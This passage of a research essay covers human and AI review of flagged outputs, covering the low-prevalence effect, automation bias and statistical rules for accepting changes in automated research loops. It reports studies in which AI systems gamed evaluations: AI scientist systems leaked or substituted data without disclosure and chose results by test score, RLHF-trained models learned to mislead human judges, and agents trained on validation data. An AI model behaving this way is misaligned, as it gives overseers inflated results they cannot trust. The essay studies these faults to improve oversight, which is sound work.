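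Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. One is a shifted criterion, and the other is earlier quitting, where people give up on each new image sooner after a long run of images with nothing in them. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argue that prevalence affects both. They found that the time people took to declare an image empty changed with prevalence, but the time they took to report a target did not. Fleck and Mitroff also found that people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the images leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit.

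Some researchers dispute this account. Fleck and Mitroff let the other half of their participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. These people missed 27% of the rare tools at first but only 10% after corrections, so they had often seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. With corrections, the difference between common and rare tools was no longer statistically significant. But this group had only ten people, and they still missed 10% of rare tools compared with 4% of common ones, so the effect may only have shrunk. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Other researchers blame lapses of attention, as in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the early-quitting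 explanation for moving displays.

The cause matters for review. A reviewer who approves outputs with a keystroke every few seconds could easily make the slips Fleck and Mitroff describe, and an undo button would help. Reflexive approval is unlikely when a reviewer spends 15 minutes on a patch, but they can still stop reading too soon or explain away a suspicious line.

### Does it happen to professionals?

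Breast cancer screening is a suitable test because cancer is rare among the women screened. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on the accuracy of people reading medical images. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. This measure captures sensitivity but ignores where the reader sets the criterion. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had moved with prevalence, as a shifted criterion would predict. The 2003 result therefore does not rule out that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are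 rare.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal screening queue of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the queue only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported anything odd. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

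The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would work against their result. A change of criterion may also not fully explain the difference. Radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which gives a rough sensitivity (d′) of 1.4 and 1.8 respectively, whereas a change of criterion alone would leave d′ the same. Fifty cancers are too few to rule out chance, but ending the search sooner or ordinary clinical distraction could also lower d′ in the clinic.

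Other results are mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, as the usual account predicts, but novices became less willing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People set a stricter criterion when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

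### When people widen the definition instead

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found what looks like the reverse. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Neither warning people in advance nor paying them to stay consistent prevented this.

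One of the seven studies in the paper comes closer to document review. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. They lowered their criterion, whereas the searchers in the baggage experiments raised theirs.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the conflict to feedback. They repeated the dot experiment online and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. When participants were told after each dot whether they were right, they became stricter about calling a dot blue. Without feedback, the same people became more willing to call a dot blue. The explanation is that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" very often, suspect that this is too often, and say "yes"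 a little more. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and say "yes" less. People who had feedback first also kept some of their strictness after it stopped.

Feedback does not fully explain the effect of rarity. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their participants still missed three times as many rare tools. In the pooled data of Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial increased the shift by about one standard deviation, but the shift did not generally reverse without it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on identifying cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became stricter with feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it.

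A person reviewing flagged outputs rarely learns immediately whether an approval was right, so the laboratory rate of 30% may overstate the problem. The reviewer may instead become pickier as outputs improve, reject borderline work that would have passed a year earlier, and conclude that the system has not improved. We don't yet know which tendency is stronger in code or research review. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge pictures within seconds. *You shall not pass* studied a task closer to checking documents, in which people compare identity photographs. When mismatches were rare, people accepted a larger share of them, although their ability to tell a match from a mismatch changed little.

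### What this means for flagged outputs

A reviewer of outputs flagged as successful is looking for false successes. A better scorer makes these rarer, and the reviewer then misses a larger share of them, though the number missed can still fall. The table applies the measured miss rates to 1,000 flagged outputs.

| Miss rates from | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Share the reviewer misses | Wrong outputs approved |
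|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 100 | 19% | 19 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 20 | 31% | 6 |

At the 2005 rates, the reviewer is four times as likely to miss each error with the better scorer, yet approved errors fall from 35 to 3. A large enough improvement in the scorer must reduce the number of approved errors. If only 35 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, a reviewer who accepted every output would approve no more errors than the careful reviewer did when 500 were wrong.

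Flagging more outputs can undo the gain. If a team trusts its better scorer and flags about 12 times as many outputs, with the same share wrong, it will again approve 35 errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because the scorer has removed the obvious ones. The reviewer's work also becomes very unrewarding. A reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs catches 465 errors if the queue contains 500, but only 7 if it contains 10, or one for every 143 outputs read.

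In many systems, errors are far more common than this. In the 10,000-output example, 62% of flagged outputs were false successes, so a reviewer would see errors constantly, and these experiments give no reason to expect a high miss rate. Harmful side effects may be missed more often, since only 0.5% of those runs had one. A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at catching ordinary bugs may similarly miss a rare one, such as a patch that deletes a backup.

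### How much checking is worth it

At one catch per 143 outputs, a reviewer might reasonably ask whether to keep reading so carefully. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats this as a problem of cost. A worker receives a draft that is wrong with probability q and checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, the time needed to find it varies, with a mean of κ minutes, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

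s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

An error that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, often to somebody else. The worker chooses V to minimise the expected total:

V + q [ s(V) R + (1 − s(V)) c ]

Another minute of checking pays for itself as long as it lowers the second term by more than a minute. Differentiating and setting the result to zero gives the best checking time,

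V* = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, the worker should not check. If q is above q†, the share of drafts that go out with an error is q e^(−V*/κ), which equals q† for any q in this range.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error loses ten hours and q† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is 12 minutes per draft, and the worker misses 8% of the wrong ones. If 2% are wrong, the best time is 4 minutes and the worker misses 42% of them. If 1% are wrong, the best time is under a minute and the worker misses 85%. In every case, 0.85% of all drafts go out wrong.

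The model thus produces a prevalence effect even in a worker who reasons without error. It also implies that a better system makes the work faster but does not make the results more reliable until the system is good enough to use unchecked. The volunteers in the 2005 experiment reduced their effort by less than the model would, since the share of images on which they missed a target fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. But they had no set penalty for errors, and a search took seconds. The constant escape rate also depends heavily on the exponential search curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the rate drifted.

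One conclusion holds for any search curve. A worker who believes errors are rarer than they are will check less, or at any rate no more, and will let at least as many through. Suppose the worker thinks errors are m times rarer than they are, and would still do some checking. Then the number of escapes rises by a factor of m, and the expected loss is

κ (m − 1 − ln m)

With κ = 5 and m = 10, the worker saves about 12 minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting the time later lost to the extra errors. A worker who is too suspicious by the same factor loses 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, erring on the side of checking too much therefore wastes less time.

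### An AI reviewer that trusted the wrong number

Lijo then ran an experiment on one AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, not on people. The reviewer received short briefs with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, and could look up lines of the companies' official filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours (600 minutes) lost. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

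When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it mostly switched from checking nothing to checking everything, whereas Lijo's formula predicts a gradual increase. At a 2% error rate, three quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5%, about half checked everything, and from 10% upwards they all did. Only 4% of reviews used some but not all of the nine lookups, although a few lookups would have caught a fair share of the errors.

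In the main test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure, and the instructions gave the rate as either 30% or 3%. When told 3%, the reviewer checked an average of 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when told 30%. It missed a wrong figure in 9 of 40 briefs (22.5%) when told 3%, and in none when told 30%. Under the stated time values, checking less saved about 21 minutes per brief but led to a later loss of 135 minutes.

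Across the three versions of the test, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. It missed the other 16 errors because it never looked up such a line. The third version added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing, and wrong figures got through in 17.5% of briefs.

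The reviewer's reasoning was sound, because skipping the check would have been cheaper if the error rate had really been 3%. But that figure was wrong, and teams that use automated reviewers often supply such a figure, for instance by telling the reviewer what share of past patches passed. The experiment is small, with one model, errors that Lijo planted, and prices written into the instructions, and a person would not follow the arithmetic so literally.

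There is some comparable evidence on people's effort. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, with different information about how many abnormal images to expect. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses the viewing times from that study and a similar one. Radiologists who expected 9 of the 30 images to be abnormal spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image, while those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds.

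Reviewers who spend half as long don't necessarily miss twice as many errors. Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade-press report on such research, quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that such expectations affected the skills of expert readers. People can adjust their effort to a stated rate, as the AI reviewer did, without a measurable loss of accuracy, at least when the lowest stated rate is 30%. Flagged outputs from a very good scorer would have an error rate far below that.

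### What a pass mark does to judgement

A flag also changes how people read the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict against other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%.

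The ten correct suggestions resemble the false error rate in Lijo's test, since they gave the readers a track record that the later suggestions did not match. But these radiologists were looking at the image that contradicted the machine, so not opening the evidence can't be the whole explanation. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested whether people relied too much on computer prompts when cancers were rare. Participants missed fewer cancers with correct prompts, but they missed a large proportion of cancers when the prompt was wrong.

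If a scorer is right 95% of the time and a reviewer 80%, the reviewer will be right more often by always agreeing with the scorer. That is a weak reason to defer in success-triggered review, because the reviewer's job is to catch the scorer's errors, and a reviewer who always agrees catches none of them, even if each agreement was the better bet.

The same problem appears in ordinary office work. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, published in 2026, in which consultants worked on a problem chosen to be harder for GPT-4 than it looked. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, which also had an overview of how to prompt the model, was right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Over-trust would explain these results, but so would low stakes, since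 a consultant in an experiment has little reason to double-check. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and the kinds of problem on which people make mistakes will have changed.

A high score can also make reviewers more forgiving of how the system obtained it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had students judge decisions made under uncertainty, such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky heart operation. The students knew everything the decision-maker had known, and also knew the outcome. They rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although they said, when asked, that the outcome should not count.

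In success-triggered review, the reviewer nearly always sees a good outcome because only outputs flagged as successful are sent for review. If an agent tried thirty random settings until one scored well, or skipped a validation step and got lucky, the reviewer reads about the process knowing that it worked. Some experimenters on research loops have given reviewers the logs as well as the paper, which supplies more evidence, but the reviewers still see the outcome. Knowing the outcome could distort judgments of side effects even more, since a reviewer can easily see a disabled safeguard as a clever shortcut when the result is a record score. Baron and Hershey did not test anything like this, so extending their findings to this kind of review is a plausible guess.

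Training can also make a model's errors harder for reviewers to catch. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, one on questions about long texts and one on programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. They accepted the models' answers more often after training, although the models had become no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. In some cases the trained model had learned to invent supporting evidence or to write programs that were harder to read.

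Those models are long out of date, and the numbers don't carry over to current ones. The mechanism still applies wherever approvals influence what the system produces. If a team trains its agent on the outputs that reviewers accepted, the training rewards good work and also any flaws those reviewers fail to notice. This can happen without training the agent if the scorer is a model that imitates human approval, because picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs then favours the most persuasive ones.

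### Remedies

Planting known errors in the queue is the most direct response, and it can serve two purposes. The first is to make errors less rare. Suppose a queue of 1,000 outputs contains 20 errors. Adding 89 wrong outputs raises the share of errors from 2% to 10%. If reviewers then behaved like the participants in Fleck and Mitroff, they would miss 19% of the real errors instead of 31%, and would approve about 4 of the 20 instead of 6. They would have to read 9% more outputs, and someone would have to write 89 convincing errors.

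Experiments disagree about whether planted cases help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* supports using them, though its review of earlier work calls the low-prevalence effect particularly stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an earlier series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback during the bursts. It also increased false alarms, as a looser criterion for reporting targets would. For a software team, that would mean more good patches sent back.

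The second purpose of planted errors is to measure how often reviewers miss errors, and the case for this use is stronger. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method of inserting cases as a routine quality check. If reviewers miss 15 of 50 planted errors, their estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. Without planted errors, a team could not tell whether a month with no reported errors meant good outputs or inattentive reviewers. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of planted errors that copied a figure from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

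When errors are rare, telling reviewers after every item whether they were right mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In the pooled data of Caruso and colleagues, this feedback increased the shift towards "nothing there". Feedback that stresses misses has the opposite effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from telling people that they had missed targets when they had not. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses even reversed the effect. An employer could hardly keep up such a deception, but could give prompt and prominent feedback on the real errors that reviewers approved. Money may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that distributing rewards unequally improved the detection of rare targets, although prevalence still influenced people more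 than reward did.

Reviewers can instead judge the output before they see its score. Evidence on AI reviewers suggests that hiding the score works better than warning about it. Lijo cites two studies from 2026. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that model judges leaned towards earlier scores even when told to disregard them. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that, in security reviews of code, removing misleading descriptions restored a model's ability to detect flaws, which warnings had not done.

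In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the system's findings agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a judgement first makes reviewers more independent, but doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

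Hiding the score also doesn't hide the scorer's verdict, because the reviewer can infer it from the flag. To conceal the verdict, the team would have to mix in some outputs that the scorer rejected. In the 10,000-output example, more than 99% of rejected outputs are bad, so adding some would also raise the share of bad outputs in the queue, much as planted errors do, without anyone having to invent errors. The team would have to choose rejected outputs that look finished, because reviewers could easily tell that the scorer had rejected any that crashed or scored absurdly low.

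## Experiments on automated research loops

Even a careful reviewer who judges each output without knowing its score sees only the outputs the system selected. Several research teams have studied this selection by running automated research loops on problems with known answers. They can then count how often a loop accepts a change that doesn't help, and check whether its final report gives any sign of the mistake.

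### Faults behind a finished paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task, write and run the experiments, and produce a paper. The researchers looked for four faults: favouring easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and using test scores to choose which result to publish.

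Models may have memorised existing benchmarks, so the researchers invented a task. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers generated the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and the highest score a method could legitimately reach.

In a test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick four datasets from a list of 20 built to be increasingly difficult. The datasets had random names, and the list was shuffled for every run. The systems were also given the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. When The AI Scientist v2 saw those accuracies, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but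 took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that has learned the rule perfectly can then score only about 80% or 70%, and a score well above that suggests that it had access to the test labels. Neither system had looked at them, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in 5 of 20 runs, including three at 100%, because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made itself. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in 2 of 20 runs and disclosed neither. Without knowing about the flipped labels, a reader of the paper would take a score of 100% as an excellent result and not realize that it was impossible.

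To test whether the systems chose metrics that flattered their results, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to items with many different shapes and the other to items with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one version came out lower. They found no evidence that either system selected the version with the higher score. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it was lower. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it substituted other measures, such as training loss.

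The clearest fault was in how the systems chose between experiments. Each system produces several candidates, and an internal scorer picks the one to develop or report. The researchers took sets of five candidates, ranked by their results on training and validation data, and reversed the order of their test scores so that the top-ranked candidate had the worst test score. A scorer that did not use test scores would have made the same choices as before.

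| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Because the test set helped to pick the winner, the winner's curse inflates the test score that the paper then presents as independent evidence.

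The team next tested whether a reviewer, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could catch these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. When the model saw only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, close to chance. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74.0% of the time, catching 78% of the faulty projects but misclassifying 30% of the sound ones as faulty.

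A verdict of "faulty" based on the paper alone multiplies the odds of a fault by 47.0/44.3, or 1.06, so it carries almost no information. With logs and code, the factor is 78.3/30.0, or 2.6, which is useful but far from conclusive. If one project in ten had a fault, more than three quarters of these "faulty" verdicts would still be wrong.

Logs and code helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the systems did not leak data on their own and the researchers planted the cases by hand. Selection by test score was the hardest fault to catch even with the full record, with the detector finding 67% of cases, up from 32%. A newer model or a patient human expert would presumably do better with the logs, but neither could do much better without them, because a paper that describes one experiment doesn't show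 how many others the system ran and dropped.

### Changes that only seemed to help

The reversed scores in that experiment were artificial, so they do not indicate how often a real search adopts a useless change. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured this in a loop much like autoresearch. The task was to predict the type of forest on a patch of land from 54 facts about its terrain and soil. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the prediction program. The loop scored them all on a fixed evaluation set and kept the best one if it beat the current program. Another 50,000 examples, which the loop never used, showed whether each accepted change had really helped. If it had not, Sun and colleagues counted it as a false promotion, a false success that also becomes the starting point for later rounds.

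Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation items, the loop accepted 390 changes, and 75 of them (19%) were false promotions. Every run had at least one. With 10,000 evaluation items, there were still 71 false promotions, about 17% of the accepted changes.

Five times as much evaluation data probably helped so little because the loop accepts any gain, however small. A change with no real effect has close to an even chance of scoring slightly higher than the current program, whatever the size of the evaluation set. A larger set does make the mistakes smaller. The worst false promotion lowered accuracy by 0.89 percentage points with 2,000 items and by 0.61 with 10,000. The counts themselves are slightly uncertain, since even 50,000 examples leave some noise. If two versions of the program disagree on 5% of examples, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 0.1 points, so some changes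 with almost no effect are probably misclassified.

False promotions have three causes. The first is the winner's curse, which comes from picking the best of eight candidates. The second is repetition. If a useless change had a 5% chance of passing and the loop tested one per round, about ten would pass in 200 rounds. Both problems would remain even if the loop drew new evaluation items every time. The third cause, adaptive dependence, comes from reusing the same items. Earlier scores influence the proposer's later proposals, which gradually fit the quirks of those items.

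A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an evaluation set contains 2,000 yes-or-no questions, and a system that knows nothing submits 200 sets of random answers. After each submission, it learns only whether the set scored above 50%. The best of the 200 sets would score about 53% through the winner's curse alone. But the system can reverse every set that scored below half and take a majority vote on each question. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on these 2,000 questions, and the vote combines the 200 small advantages. The combined answers score about 60%, but they would score 50% on new questions.

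### Dividing an error budget over possible histories

Under REUSE, the rule Sun and colleagues propose, the proposer learns only whether a change was accepted, never its score. The example above shows that this restriction is not enough by itself, because the system there also received only yes-or-no replies. But such replies do limit what the proposer can learn to a quantifiable amount.

Suppose a loop tests one candidate per round. Before the third round, only four histories are possible, because each of the first two candidates either passed or failed. The evaluation set can influence the third candidate only by determining which of those histories occurred. Over three rounds, the proposer could therefore submit at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different candidates, and the evaluation set does not affect which candidates are on that list. Dividing a 5% error budget among the seven keeps the chance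 of accepting any useless candidate below 5%, whichever path the search takes.

With K candidates per round and p promotions so far, the number of possible histories before round t is C(t − 1, p) × K^p, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the p rounds in which a promotion occurred. REUSE gives each comparison in round t the budget

δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

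where α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, here 5%. The factor t(t + 1) spreads the budget over the rounds, since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The next factor spreads it over the possible numbers of promotions in the same way. The rest of the denominator covers the histories and the K candidates in the current round.

The test uses only the evaluation items that just one of the two programs, old or new, gets right, and counts how often the new one wins. If the new program is no better, it should win at most about half of these, like heads in coin tosses. Half of δ goes to this test, and the other half to a lower bound on the total improvement. The next table gives the number of wins each rule would require if the programs differed on 100 items. The REUSE rows assume one candidate per test.

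| Rule | Wins needed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keep any gain | 51 |
| Test each candidate with a 5% error rate | 59 |
| Split 5% evenly over 1,600 candidates | 71 |
| REUSE, first test | 63 |
| REUSE, fifth test, after three promotions | 72 |
| REUSE, 101st test, after one promotion | 79 |

Sun and colleagues ran all four rules on the same 30 starting points. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy on the 50,000 separate examples.

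| Rule | Evaluation items | Accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Test each at 5% | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Split 5% evenly | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |
| Keep the best | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Test each at 5% | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Split 5% evenly | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
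| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions, but the loop that made 75 ended up just as accurate. The difference between 7.04 and 7.02 is far smaller than its standard error of 0.25. Most false promotions made the program only slightly worse, and over 200 rounds the real improvements easily outweighed them. A team that cares only about the final program loses almost nothing here by keeping the best candidate every time.

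The simple rule is worse for a team that reads the accepted changes. Its reviewers would have to read 390 changes under the simple rule and 97 under REUSE, for the same final accuracy. Nearly a fifth of the 390 would also give them a false idea of what helps. False promotions would matter more, too, if each accepted change went straight to customers, or if the search were too short to recover from them.

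The error budget deserves only part of the credit for REUSE's results. REUSE also screened its drafts on 20,000 development items before submitting them, and in a separate set of ten runs it tested only about four candidates per run on the evaluation set. Each change it accepted improved accuracy by about 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the simple rule. Small steps would rarely have passed. The smallest improvement that the test detects reliably is about

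√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of evaluation items and d is the share on which the programs differ. With d at 5% and n at 2,000, this comes to 1.6 points for the very first test and rises from there. A variant that tested a candidate on the evaluation set in every round accepted only one change per run with 2,000 items, and about three with 10,000. It made no false promotions, but its strictness must have cost it many missed successes.

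When the researchers cut the development set to 500 items and relaxed the screening, nine useless candidates reached the test over ten runs, and the test rejected all nine. Without the test, the same loop made six false promotions.

A less strict rule may often be good enough. With 10,000 items, testing each candidate at the 5% level let through only 3 false promotions in about 240 and gave the highest final gain, though its lead over REUSE was well within the noise. *PACE* (2026) defends this kind of control over individual decisions. When its author tried a correction across the whole run, the loop sometimes missed the real improvement. PACE's own test gathers paired comparisons until the evidence is strong enough, whereas Sun and colleagues' imitation of it fixed the number in advance. The choice between the rules depends on whether a false success or a missed success does more harm, so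 a loop that can correct a bad change an hour later can use the looser rule.

### Why reused benchmarks often hold up

In the example with random answers, reuse inflated the score by ten points. The simple loop of Sun and colleagues overstated its final gain by far less, 0.43 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 with 10,000. Machine learning researchers have long reused some benchmarks heavily and been misled less than theory allows.

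The best-known check concerns CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. At first, these drops look like the effect of reusing the same test sets for years.

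The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, although they would have lost the most if reuse were the cause, since they came at the end of the longest period of tuning on the old images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test sets went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. The old scores overstated absolute accuracy but ranked the models reliably, and an accept-or-reject rule depends on the ranking.

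One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them have far fewer separate chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated guesses would. The paper also cites Blum and Hardt's argument that researchers learn little about the test set if they check only whether they have beaten the previous best.

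Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used AI agents to test their suspicion that good machine learning strategies are short. A strategy that fits into a few words cannot encode the quirks of thousands of validation items. One agent searched for good models on eight datasets, often for hundreds of rounds, and saw only its validation scores. A second agent condensed each record-setting strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, which had the training data but not the validation data or the first agent's code, then tried to rebuild the model from the prompt. Its model came within 5% of the original or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. The first agent's validation scores also stayed close to its scores on data it never saw.

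In another test, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. It did as well as or slightly better than an agent that saw full scores on all eight datasets. Like Sun and colleagues, the researchers could then count the possible histories. If the agent submits at most T models, and j of them set a new record, there are at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) histories, because the first model always sets a record. The gap between the current best model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is then at most

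√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error for that record. With 50 submissions and 5,000 validation items, this gives 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. The observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

These results are compatible with a 19% rate of false promotions. The bound limits the error in the current best model's score, but it does not guarantee that each new record was an improvement. Typical steps in the forest experiment were worth half a point, and a score accurate to within two points is too imprecise to show whether a half-point step is real. A reused benchmark can therefore estimate the final model's performance well while misjudging many of the steps that led to it, and a reviewer of flagged changes reads those steps.

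Bertran and colleagues also found that reuse did serious harm under some conditions. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. In 38 of 102 records, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Rebuilding the model from a short prompt detected all 38 cases, with false alarms on 6 of the other 64. A review team could use the same check on flagged results, which would require one new training run for each. The check assumes that the language model's own training data did not include the validation data, which is hard to confirm for famous datasets.

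### A hidden test set with an unlimited number of tries

Anthropic's automated researchers worked under conditions between these two. They could not see the test answers, but they could ask for their score as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

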